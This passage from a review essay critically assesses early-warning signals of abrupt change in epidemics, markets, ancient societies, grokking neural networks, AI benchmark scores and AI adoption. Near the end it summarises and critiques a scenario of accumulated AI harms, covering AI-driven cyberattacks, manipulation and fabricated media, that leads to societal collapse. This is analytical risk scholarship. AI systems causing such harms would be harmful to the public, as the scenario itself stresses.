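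Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence*, looked for signals before the second wave in ten places, including Austria, Japan and the Australian state of Victoria. They estimated the number of active cases each day and computed the indicators in 14-day windows, using no data from after each window. They dated each second wave to the first day when R was almost certainly above 1. They tested whether Kendall's τ could distinguish earlier periods from the one that began 30 days before that date and ended 5 days after it.

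From theory, they expected good results only where R approached 1 slowly and the fluctuations roughly followed a bell curve. They judged that six places came closer to these conditions than the other four. The table gives the AUC for each group as a range across two ways of removing the trend.

| Indicator | Six places closer to the assumptions | Four other places |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.67–0.71 | 0.09–0.20 |
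| Autocorrelation | 0.52–0.53 | 0.28–0.50 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.36–0.40 | 0.04–0.10 |
| Skewness | 0.47–0.55 | 0.29–0.46 |

Variance had some predictive skill in the first group, but autocorrelation did little better than guessing. With 14 daily values and a φ of 0.90, the standard error of the estimated φ is about 0.11, which is larger than the rise in the example above. In the second group, variance tended to fall before the wave, possibly because it was still declining after the first wave.

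Even the result for variance has limited practical use. R had probably crossed 1 some days before the official start of each wave, since that date required near certainty that R was above 1. The longest lead time was five days, in Luxembourg, which was running more than 70,000 tests a week for about 600,000 people. The earlier periods used for comparison included the decline of the first wave. Variance tends to follow the number of cases, so it may partly have distinguished shrinking outbreaks from growing ones, which a case count also does. A health agency also could not have known in advance which group it belonged to, because the sorting used data up to the second wave and beyond.

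Other COVID-19 studies found mixed results. O'Brien and Clements (2021), in *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*, combined variance, autocorrelation and skewness in data from 24 countries. The combinations could predict sharp increases in cases, but less reliably in some waves than in others. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* found that most indicators fell before the second wave in Europe. Simulations suggested that this happened because the epidemic had too little time to settle after the first wave and conditions then changed too quickly. Slowing down is thus highly plausible in epidemics, but difficult to detect in time to be useful.

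### Stock market crashes

In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (2016), Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues analysed about four years of daily Dow Jones values before each of the 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008 crashes. They ended each series at the index's peak so that the crash could not affect the results. Variance rose strongly before all four crashes, while autocorrelation had a weak trend or none. They found broadly the same pattern in two other American indexes and in the main German and British ones.

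Their explanation is that the shocks grew while stability stayed the same. They simulated a market with two stable states, kept it far from the fold and gradually increased the noise. Variance rose but autocorrelation did not, and the market eventually jumped to its lower state.

This fits the data, but autocorrelation may be a poor test of stability here. Guttal and colleagues first subtracted a smooth curve that follows the index closely, so the remaining fluctuations return to zero whether or not the market has a stable state. Variance is also ambiguous because it can rise with prices, just as the variance of algae can rise with their abundance. Volatility, the variance of percentage returns, avoids this problem, and it did not rise consistently before the 1987 crash on the NASDAQ or the 2000 crash in the Dow and the S&P 500.

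Guttal and colleagues looked for false alarms by searching 115 years of Dow data for periods when both variance and the strength of slow fluctuations had a τ above 0.9. They found 16, matched nine to a later crisis and called the other seven false alarms. They set no limit on the time between a signal and the crisis, so a signal that began in June 1926 counts as a warning of the October 1929 crash, and one from December 1995 counts as a warning of the March 2000 crash. If a crisis had to follow within a year of the signal's start, only seven of the 16 would be correct. One of those seven came before a 1983 crisis in Israel, which has no obvious connection to American shares.

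Still, the signals covered only about a fifth of the 115 years, and all four major crashes began during a signal or within days of its end. That would be unlikely by chance, but before running the search, the researchers had already seen variance rise ahead of those crashes. Rising variance may therefore be a rough guide to financial risk, even if no bifurcation causes it.

*Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* (Diks, Hommes and Wang, 2019) reports evidence of slowing down before the 1987 crash, but mixed or insignificant results for the 1997 Asian crisis and the crashes of 2000 and 2008. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would give a false signal for at least one of four independent crises about 19% of the time.

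### Neolithic farmers and Pueblo villages

Archaeologists can study collapses that no warning could have influenced, but they must infer how people lived from what survives. In *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse*, Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016) used radiocarbon dates to estimate population in nine European regions between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. A radiocarbon date gives a range of possible calendar years, each with a probability. They added up the probabilities for all the dates in a region, assuming that more people leave more datable remains.

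Variance and autocorrelation both rose before the population collapsed in seven of the nine regions. If each indicator were equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of at least seven joint rises would be about 0.1% if the two were independent, but 9% if they always moved together. Downey and colleagues used simulations to test whether biased sampling, errors in converting radiocarbon dates to calendar years, or the gradual loss of older remains could explain the rises, and concluded that this was unlikely.

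Some statisticians and archaeologists reject summed radiocarbon dates because the sums mix real changes with dating uncertainty. Suppose the number of finds varies independently from year to year, and dating errors spread each find over a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years. Points 20 years apart on the summed curve then have a correlation of 0.78. If the standard deviation grows to 40 years, the correlation rises to 0.94. But the variance would halve, so growing dating errors alone would not explain why correlation and variance both rose.

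Tree rings give much more precise dates. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) counts the trees people felled each year for buildings in what is now the south-western United States, between about AD 500 and 1300. Construction repeatedly grew then collapsed as people changed their settlements, architecture and pottery. The researchers treat tree felling as an indirect measure of people's attitude to the existing way of life.

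Their model shows why that attitude might tip. The average attitude A runs from −1, when everyone is content, to 1, when everyone wants change. It depends on how serious people think their problems are, P, and on how strongly they conform to last year's attitude, c:

next A = tanh(P + cA + noise)

The tanh function keeps A between −1 and 1. If c = 2 and the noise is weak, φ rises from 0.17 at P = 0 to 0.71 at P = 0.5, and the contented state disappears at P ≈ 0.53. If c is 1 or less, there is no fold and attitudes change smoothly. Nobody can measure c for the Pueblo villages, so the model makes a tipping point plausible without showing that one existed.

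Autocorrelation and variance rose before four of the five collapses in construction. Compared with 1,000 phase-randomised surrogates per record, the rises in autocorrelation had a combined p-value of 0.0038. Poor maize harvests alone do not explain the collapses, because equally bad years often passed without a collapse.

However, Scheffer and colleagues looked for trends in periods when construction was growing, and larger counts can raise both the variance and φ. Suppose the underlying demand for timber fluctuates by 20% around its average with a φ of 0.6, and random scatter adds a variance equal to the average count. With an average of 10 trees a year, the counts have a variance of 14 and a φ of 0.17. With 40 trees a year, the variance is 104 and φ is 0.37, although demand recovers from disturbances as quickly as before. Phase-randomised surrogates don't reproduce this effect, because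 their average stays constant.

The study has no comparable periods of growth that did not end in collapse, and the researchers chose the start of each collapse by eye. The exception, the final emigration of the late 1200s, lacked a signal. The researchers suggest that either the data were too noisy or drought and outside pressures caused the emigration.

In the same region, *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) found that variation in settlement size increased before both a critical and a non-critical transformation. A society's recovery rate can also change because people learn. According to *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, population downturns tended to make the survivors more resilient, perhaps because they passed on what they had learned.

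### Electric vehicles

People want some abrupt changes to happen. *Predicting tipping points*, in the 2023 Global Tipping Points report, describes "early opportunity indicators" for such changes and uses electric vehicles as its example. Abrams and colleagues list several feedbacks in this market. More electric cars make charging stations more worthwhile, encourage manufacturers to invest, make batteries cheaper and make the cars seem less risky to other buyers.

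The report gives two measures of a market's resilience: how quickly it recovers from a known event, such as a policy change, and the long-term trend in its lag-1 autocorrelation. Slower recovery in the market for petrol cars could mean that they are losing their dominance, and faster recovery in the market for electric cars could mean that they are becoming established. The first measure is like testing recovery from a deliberate disturbance in the laboratory, except that buyers may anticipate a policy change. If they rush to order before a subsidy ends, for example, sales stay high for several months and autocorrelation rises, even though the market may be as stable as before.

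A sudden take-off in sales is not enough to show a tipping point. Suppose the market share x of electric cars follows the standard S-shaped curve, dx/dt = rx(1 − x), with r constant at 0.5 per year. The share takes 4.8 years to grow from 1% to 10%, then 4.4 years to grow from 10% to 50%. The feedback is the same in both stages, even though the second looks like a sudden change. The only threshold in this equation is at r = 0, and the market passed it before sales visibly took off.

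### What to measure, and who is watching

Social scientists often have no agreed variable to follow, whereas a lake ecologist can measure chlorophyll. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals in social-ecological systems* (2023) gives the example of a village whose fish stocks collapse. Surveys could show when villagers stop fishing, but researchers would need interviews to find out when villagers stop seeing themselves as a fishing community. Researchers rarely repeat interviews often enough to calculate an autocorrelation. Where regular data exist, the way people collect them may change. If a country doubles its testing, it may record twice as many infections and larger fluctuations while the reproduction number R stays the same.

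Expectations can also produce a signal. Global Tipping Points notes that the autocorrelation of posts on Twitter can rise simply because a holiday is approaching. In financial markets, traders' forecasts affect the prices they are trying to forecast. Diks and colleagues call this expectations feedback in their 2015 working paper.

People can also change the forcing deliberately and quickly. Proverbio and colleagues ended their COVID-19 data in mid-September 2020 because many countries were introducing measures that rapidly changed the epidemic's course. A government that closes schools can lower R within days, too quickly for indicators computed over a 14-day window to track.

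If people act on a published warning, they change the outcome that researchers would use to score it. Suppose that 60 out of 100 epidemic alarms would be followed by a new wave if nobody reacted. If people respond to every alarm and prevent half of those waves, only 30 alarms will appear correct, although the indicator is as good as before. A market alarm can have the opposite effect. If 20 out of 100 alarms would precede a crash anyway, and panic selling after the other 80 causes 10 more crashes, 30 alarms will appear correct.

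Researchers can partly avoid this problem by testing an indicator on data from before anyone used it, as Guttal and colleagues did with the Dow. But once traders start to follow the indicator, they may behave differently from those in the historical data. To measure the effect of the warnings, a health agency could calculate the indicator for every district but publish it only in some, chosen at random. The districts would have to be far enough apart that a warning published in one did not change behaviour in another, and the agency would have to justify withholding a warning that might be right.

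## Abrupt learning in neural networks

Training runs are the closest counterpart in AI to the laboratory populations that researchers drove to collapse. Researchers can record every step, repeat a run many times, and change one setting to produce or prevent an abrupt change. They usually look for a sudden improvement rather than a collapse, but warning signals for either need the same tests.

### Memorising first, generalising later

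A neural network's answers depend on its weights, numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. At each step, the training program computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are on a batch of examples, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Many researchers also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

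In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but does poorly on new ones until much later, when its accuracy on them rises abruptly. Power and co-workers first reported it in 2022, in small networks learning arithmetic. A typical task is modular addition, where the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by, say, 97. In Yang's *Feature Lottery?* (2026), networks memorised their training examples by about step 250 but generalised only at about step 8,900.

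*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) treats fitting the data, learning a useful feature and reaching high accuracy on new examples as three distinct events. An indicator may detect the feature long before accuracy rises, or a feature that never leads to high accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the scoring can also exaggerate a jump. Suppose a ten-word answer is marked correct only if every word is right, and errors are independent. As accuracy per word rises from 80% to 90% to 99%, the share of answers marked correct rises from 11% to 35% to 90%.

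Weight decay plays a role like that of dilution in the yeast experiments. Verma's *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) found that almost no networks grokked when weight decay was below about 0.016, and nearly all did at 0.1. The amount of training data also matters. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) trained 16 networks on each of three training sets of different sizes, and 0, 11 and 16 of them grokked. Where only some runs grok, even harmless numerical noise in the computation can affect the outcome, according to *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026). It recommends reporting the share of runs that grok over many random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices.

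### Why slowing down need not come first

The theory of critical slowing down assumes that a system starts in a stable state, which disappears as some condition slowly changes. In an ordinary grokking run, however, the training data and weight decay stay fixed, and the network may never have been in a stable state.

The network may instead be near a saddle, a point that is stable in some directions and unstable in others. Suppose a displacement in an unstable direction starts at a millionth of its final size and grows by 0.2% per step. It takes about 4,600 steps to reach 1% of its final size, but only about 2,300 more to reach its full size. Accuracy could therefore stay flat for a long time and then jump, even though the growth rate is constant.

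Yang interprets grokking as a slow escape from a saddle. If noise instead carries the network over a barrier, slowing down would give no warning. A power law in the weight decay fits Yang's escape times much better than the standard formula for crossing a barrier does, but this result comes from one task.

Other abrupt changes in AI training might be discontinuous. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) argues that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose diversity discontinuously, and that critical slowing down therefore cannot warn of the loss. This conclusion is too general, because theory predicts critical slowing down before a fold, which also produces a discontinuous jump.

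Training noise adds a further problem, because it depends on the learning rate. Consider a single weight w near the bottom of a valley with curvature h. If η is the learning rate and ξ is random error from using only a batch of the data, one step gives

next w = (1 − ηh)w + ηξ

The lag-1 autocorrelation φ is then 1 − ηh. With h = 1, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises φ from 0.90 to 0.99 and reduces the variance about tenfold, although the valley has not changed. Many training schedules lower the learning rate over time, so an analyst could easily mistake the schedule's effect for a warning. Yang's grokking runs had no batch noise, because every step used the whole training set.

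### From loss curves to hidden states

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for early warnings of grokking in the loss. They trained networks with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and measured how strongly the loss oscillated in the first 400 steps. A map of the oscillations across these settings resembled a map of accuracy on unseen examples after 10,000 steps. The maps included settings without grokking, but their resemblance doesn't provide a rule for raising an alarm or that rule's error rates. They also found that high learning rates increased the oscillations without directly causing grokking.

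Later researchers mostly measured other properties of the network:

- Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, takes one training step on each of two batches, then repeats this from the same starting point in the opposite order. The distance between the two end points, adjusted for the size of the steps, is the commutator defect. It is zero where the loss surface has no curvature.
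- Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, groups unseen examples by their correct answer and compares the distance between groups with the spread within them. The measurements come from the network's second-to-last layer.
- Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, track the probabilities that the network gives to the right answers on 100 training examples. Their indicator is the error of a linear model fitted to the changes in these probabilities, much like the prediction-error indicator of Nathaniel and colleagues.

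Yang derives a warning from a bifurcation. A probe, a small model that doesn't affect training, describes the network's hidden states (its internal activity) as K clusters. Each cluster has variance 1/β, and βc is one divided by the largest variance of the hidden states in any direction. When all the cluster centres coincide, the curvature of the probe's loss in the direction that would separate them is

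(β/K)(1 − β/βc)

Once β/βc exceeds 1, the curvature is negative and the centres move apart. This is a gradual pitchfork bifurcation in the probe. Yang defines it as the moment a concept emerges, but the network may not be able to use the new structure until much later.

The table gives the main result of each study. The result for Xu is on SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions.

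| Study | Task | Jump in accuracy | Signal | Alarm rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notsawo and colleagues | Modular addition | About step 7,000 in one example | In the first 400 steps | None |
| Xu | SCAN | Steps 1,700 to 115,000 | 800 to 112,000 steps earlier | Taken from earlier work on arithmetic |
| Golwala | Modular multiplication | Steps 4,200 to 5,900 | 500 to 1,300 steps earlier | Chosen on one separate seed |
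| Wang and colleagues | Modular addition | About step 3,400 | Median of 1,068 steps earlier | Fixed by a rule of thumb |
| Yang | Modular addition | About step 8,900 | About step 37 | Set by theory at β/βc = 1 |

### Before the jump or during it

Golwala measured lead times up to the step at which accuracy on unseen examples passes 95%, but accuracy starts to rise earlier. In a separate test with five runs, Golwala recorded accuracy 200 steps after the alarm. It was 7% in one run, between 32% and 37% in three, and 99% in the other, while guessing would give about 1%. The alarm therefore often came when the jump had already begun or was about to begin. With more training data, networks grokked at around step 3,000, and the alarm came at the same time or 500 steps later. Golwala attributes this to the features and the accuracy improving almost together when there is more data. The rule also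 uses step 3,000 as its baseline, so it could hardly have given a warning before the jump.

Xu's alarm went off before the jump in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked, and in 14 or 15 of 15 runs on a bracket-counting task (the paper gives both numbers). But its timing is little help in predicting when the jump will come. At one learning rate on the bracket task, the alarm went off at step 200 in all three runs, which then grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

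Xu emphasises that lead time grows more than proportionally with the time a network takes to grok, with an exponent of 1.18 on SCAN, but this is not evidence that the alarm contains information about when the jump will happen. An alarm that always went off at step 1,000 would have preceded the jump by 700 steps in the fastest SCAN run and by 114,000 in the slowest, which implies an exponent of about 1.21.

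The lead also depends on how the jump is defined. For one seed on the bracket task, Xu reports a lead of 2,700 steps when accuracy must stay at or above 98% for three checks in a row, but only 400 steps when it must reach 95% once. At the highest learning rate, accuracy crossed the 98% line 80 to 87 times per run.

Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, studied a much larger network, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that learned to reason through rewards for correct final answers. They selected problems that the model came to master and found that the variance of the solution path's length peaked as accuracy jumped, not before. A peak at that moment is weak evidence of a critical point, because any switch from failure to success, however smooth, would produce one. If a share p of the solutions follows a new method whose length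 differs from the old one by d, the mixture adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance, and this term is largest when p is one half. The variance of a right-or-wrong score likewise peaks when half the answers are correct.

### Runs that never jumped

Yang's ratio passed 1 within 60 steps in all 15 runs of the main grokking experiment. Twelve of them later grokked, while the three without weight decay did not. As an alarm, the crossing would have detection and false-alarm rates of 100%. Weight decay, which researchers choose before training starts, is enough here to predict whether and roughly when a network will grok, although Yang argues that the ratio and weight decay predict this together. Counting the three runs as failures also depends on when Yang stopped them, which was at 50,000 steps. Networks with a weight decay of 0.1 took about 147,000 steps to grok.

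Yang also tried the ratio on networks that learn from images without labels. In two altered runs, the ratio diverged from its values in a normal run about eight epochs (passes through the data) before the accuracy of the resulting clusters did. One altered run ended up worse than the normal run and the other better. Yang chose the thresholds after the runs, used one seed per condition, and left an ROC analysis to future work.

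Xu reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of the controls grokked. The alarm may still have gone off in them. It requires the defect to rise tenfold and reach a minimum value, and in Xu's earlier work on arithmetic, the defect rose 30- to 50-fold in controls that did not grok. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), which presents that work, found defects 10 to 1,000 times higher in grokking runs than in controls, so a stricter threshold might separate the two.

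Wang and colleagues report false-alarm rates. They first fixed a rule that raises an alarm when the prediction error exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two successive windows. They then tested it on 17 runs with new seeds, five of which grokked.

| Alarm threshold | Grokking runs detected | False alarms in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 100% | 92% |
| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 80% | 50% |
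| 20 times baseline, once | 40% | 25% |

Wang and colleagues also report an AUC of about 0.93, which looks much better than the results in the table. No ROC curve through these three points could have an area above about 0.80, so the AUC must measure something other than the timed alarms. They describe it as a ranking of whole runs. On another group of seeds, the same rule gave almost no alarms and detected no grokking, and they acknowledge that their threshold is not calibrated. The 80% detection rate comes from only five grokking runs, so it is as uncertain as the four detections out of five in the whole-lake experiments.

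Verma decided in advance that a predictor based on the network's attention heads, which determine how it combines parts of its input, had to reach an AUC of 0.85 to count as a success. After being fitted on 998 runs, the predictor scored 0.799 on 50 others, so Verma calls the relationship correlational only. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) likewise defines a timing measure on 15 seeds and tests it on 15 new ones, but the tests include only runs that grokked.

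A warning signal that separates grokking runs from controls without weight decay may only be detecting the difference in settings. Comparing runs with identical settings but different outcomes would be a harder test. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) trained 1,000 networks on one task, of which 177 reached 95% accuracy on unseen examples. It kept only runs with a long plateau and a sharp jump. This selection suits its purpose of disturbing runs to see what changes, but it discards the runs that could reveal false alarms. If Wang and colleagues' error rates applied to all 1,000 networks, an alarm would raise the probability that a network reaches 95% accuracy from 18% to about 26%.

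## AI capability and AI-driven social change

Training runs are repeatable, but sudden AI progress usually means a jump in a series of scores, each from a different model. A discontinuous capability change is a rise far beyond what the earlier trend predicts. Dividing the excess by the earlier yearly rate gives the size of the jump in years of progress. Before looking for a warning of such a jump, an analyst has to check that the models themselves improved suddenly, because a scoring rule or test setup can also make scores jump.

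### One model, two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation introduced ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how AI systems handle unfamiliar games. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures intelligence by action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs in a new game. According to *Schema* (2026), the organisers have made 25 games public and withheld two sets of 55, and later levels count for more.

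The scoring rule can make steady improvement look sudden. If people typically finish a level in h actions and an AI system needs a larger number a, the system earns (h/a)² of the credit. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a system that needs twice as many actions as people earns 25%. Suppose each new version of a system needs half as many actions as the one before, going from eight times the human number to four, two and one. Its score on the level rises from 1.6% to 6%, 25% and 100%, so the last version adds three-quarters of the credit.

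Recent models don't seem to have improved this way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a "more binary-like pattern", in which a leading model plays about as efficiently as people once it understands a game. The average score then depends mainly on how many games the model understands, and it jumps only if a new model understands many more games than the last one did.

The harness, the software that connects a model to the game, matters more here. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had tested the same two changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

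| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning kept, conversation condensed | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses and acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage made the same comparison. The two models differ by 55 points on the Standard harness, and changing the harness accounts for the other 37. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score on the Standard harness.

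A rise of 55 points in about eight weeks is still very large, and ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change". But the best score from any developer rose by less, because *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize, 2026) had already reported a score of 30.2% in July for a model from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

A broader measure shows hardly any jump. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best score by any model has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, so the trend predicts about 165.8 by Astra's release in September. *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports a score of 167 for Astra. The difference of about 1.2 points equals roughly one month of progress and is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

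The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is a clearer candidate for a jump in the index. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, twelve weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, so the expected rise over twelve weeks was 1.4 points. The remaining 5.2 points equal about ten months of progress at that rate, or about three months if o1-mini's score is taken at the lower end of its 90% interval.

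Anyone who wants to warn of a discontinuity has to choose the series, the harness and the size of jump that counts in advance. Otherwise, they could count Astra as a success or a false alarm, depending on which benchmark they looked at afterwards.

### A frontier has no recovery rate

The capability frontier violates the first of the four assumptions behind the usual indicators because it has no equilibrium to return to. If a company releases a disappointing model, the best score stays where it was, and the model itself doesn't recover. A later model may do better, but it is a different system. An analyst can calculate φ from the sequence of best scores, but the recovery rate α derived from it has no clear meaning.

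The best scores also rise by construction, because a model enters the sequence only by beating the previous leader. Suppose there were no progress, and every new model's score came independently from the same exponential distribution. The gaps between successive records would then be independent random amounts, so the records would form a random walk with an upward drift. Their φ would be close to 1 even though the models' scores were independent and nothing was losing stability.

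There are also very few records. In Epoch AI's data, 18 models led the index from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Astra makes at least 19. Even if these were evenly spaced observations of a stable AR(1) process, a φ of 0.5 would have a standard error of

√(0.75/19) ≈ 0.20

Five more models led only among non-reasoning models. Including them would lower the error to 0.18, but it would mix two series.

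To look for a trend, the analyst must divide these observations into at least two windows. In the earlier example of a fold, φ rises from 0.37 to 0.73 over nine-tenths of the approach. With nine observations in each window, that rise is slightly smaller than the standard error of the difference. Detecting the smaller rise at the halfway point took about 450 observations per window. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, so a window of that size would cover about 60 years.

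The records are unevenly spaced, too. GPT-4 led for almost a year, while o3 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro after 16 days. If a process had a φ of 0.5 over seven weeks, its correlation would be about 0.80 over 16 days and below 0.01 over GPT-4's lead. A single φ for the whole sequence would mix these values and would tend to rise simply because companies were releasing models more often.

Changes in measurement error could be mistaken for changes in variance, the other indicator. The 90% interval is about 2.8 points wide for o1 and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, they contribute about five times as much variance for the later model. Epoch AI explains that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so the index also has to combine a changing set of tests, much as a satellite record combines data from a changing set of sensors.

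Treating the pace of progress as the stable quantity would at least make sense, since the pace might return to normal after a temporary slowdown such as a chip shortage, but the index is too imprecise to test this version of the method. A 90% interval of 5 points implies a standard error of about 1.5 points per score. If the errors are independent, the difference between two leading models seven weeks apart has a standard error of about 2.1 points. That is equivalent to about 16 points a year, which is more than the average pace of 14. Errors shared by the two models would partly cancel, but probably not by enough to reveal how quickly the pace recovers from a disturbance.

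The index contains one change of pace that could be used to test a warning signal. Epoch AI estimated that progress became 90% faster in April 2024, but its researchers later dated the start of the faster trend to the reasoning models of September 2024. Only two models had led the index before April and only five before September, too few for an analyst in 2024 to compute a meaningful trend in φ. Including all the other released models would add data, but their scores vary mostly because companies release small, cheap models alongside large ones.

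METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This measure is somewhat less arbitrary than a benchmark percentage, but it also follows a succession of different models, and in 2026 it reached the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

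As a model approaches the maximum score on a test, the sampling variance of its score shrinks, even if progress continues as before. On a test of 100 independent tasks, a model with a 50% chance of success on each has a standard error of 5 percentage points. With a 98% chance, the standard error is 1.4 points, which means the sampling variance is more than 90% lower. An analyst could mistake the smaller fluctuations for growing stability when the test has just become too easy.

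### What a survey of AI use could reveal

AI could change society abruptly without any jump in capability, for example if many firms reorganised their work around it at once. To look for early warning of such a change, researchers need a series of frequent, comparable measurements. Global Tipping Points cites work on food crises in which satellite readings of soil moisture every 3.5 days gave better warnings than less frequent data. Few social series are measured nearly that often. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms about their AI use every two weeks, is one of the better ones for AI.

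Data collected at regular intervals don't necessarily come from a system with a stable state. The share of firms using AI may rise along an S-shaped adoption curve, as with electric cars, without any equilibrium failing. Researchers would have to name the state they think is weakening, for example a way of organising an office in which people check every document, and to which firms return after trying out AI. The share of firms using AI is a poor measure of how quickly they return.

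The sampling variance of a survey also depends on the share of firms that use AI. If the survey samples n firms and the share is p, the variance is roughly p(1 − p)/n. As the share grows from 10% to 20%, the variance rises by 78%. It keeps rising until half of all firms use AI, whether or not anything is becoming unstable.

A larger problem is that the Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use. Suppose the new wording covers more kinds of use and immediately raises the measured share from 10% to 18%. Suppose also that the survey results otherwise fluctuate independently around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. In a one-year window of 26 values with the change in the middle, the variance rises from 0.25 to about 16, and φ rises from about zero to 0.87. Both indicators would give a strong alarm because of the change in wording.

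An analyst who knows about the change can repair the series by adding 8 points to the old values, which leaves their fluctuations unchanged. Multiplying the old values by 1.8 would also make the averages match, but it would more than triple their variance. The sampling variance would then appear to halve at the change, when it actually rose by 64%. It would be safer to put both questions to randomly chosen groups of firms for several months, or to analyse the two periods separately and accept the shorter records.

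Outages might be more informative than adoption figures. When a widely used AI service fails for an hour, a researcher could measure how long firms take to clear the delayed work. If recovery from similar outages took longer each year, the firms might be losing their capacity to absorb a failure. Because outages vary in length and severity, and firms that depend more on AI lose more work in each one, the researcher would need to compare similar outages and separate the initial loss from the speed of recovery.

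### Accumulating risks

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes that AI could cause a catastrophe without a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system. In this account, smaller harms build up and interact, weakening society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The harms include manipulation, security threats, mass surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and violations of rights.

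Kasirzadeh illustrates the proposal with a scenario set in 2040. AI-driven cyberattacks cut power across three continents, and markets crash, having already been distorted by AI. After years of fabricated media, people no longer trust the information they need to coordinate a response. Unrest spreads and regional conflicts grow into wars. A more resilient society might survive an attack on the power grid, but in this scenario each failure makes the next one harder to contain.

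Kasirzadeh's account resembles a gradual loss of resilience followed by a shock, so early-warning signals seem relevant to it. But Kasirzadeh assumes the feedbacks and thresholds without estimating them, leaves the threshold values to other work, and omits a detailed use of catastrophe theory as too technical for the paper's scope. The paper lists identifying early-warning signals among the open questions. The scenario therefore explains how a collapse could happen, but is not evidence that society is near a bifurcation.

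Proverbio and colleagues use a preliminary check that could help here. They map how the factors involved in a single bee's health influence one another, mark each influence as positive or negative, and multiply the signs around every loop. A loop with a positive product reinforces a change. Every loop between different factors in the bee network is positive, which makes abrupt shifts between healthy and unhealthy states plausible. The check doesn't require measuring the strength of the influences.

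One of Kasirzadeh's examples would pass a test for reinforcing feedback. Surveillance leads citizens to resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, so both influences are positive. But the escalation would die out if the loop gain were below 1. Resistance could also persuade voters or courts to restrict surveillance, which would add a negative influence. The signs of the influences therefore show where a threshold might be possible, but researchers would still have to measure their strengths.

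They might also never be shown to be more than plausible. Proverbio and colleagues note that reliably measuring an individual bee's health means killing the bee, so researchers can't track its health over time. Society's ability to cope with a crisis is similarly hard to observe without a crisis. A published index of trust or political stability could serve as a proxy, but researchers would have to show that the index recovers more slowly when resilience falls.

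Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the accumulation of many small harms is too complex to track, and replies that recognising the complexity allows better-targeted monitoring. That is a good reason to collect data on several harms together, but it doesn't show that variance or autocorrelation in those data would provide a warning. In this scenario disturbances such as cyberattacks become larger and more frequent, so variance would rise even if society recovered from each one as quickly as before.

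False alarms would also do harm. Global Tipping Points notes that failed predictions of mass famine and oil shortages made the public less willing to believe later warnings. An alarm about the collapse of civilisation, based on a rising statistic with an unknown false-alarm rate, could likewise reduce trust in later warnings about AI.

### Testing a network of AI agents

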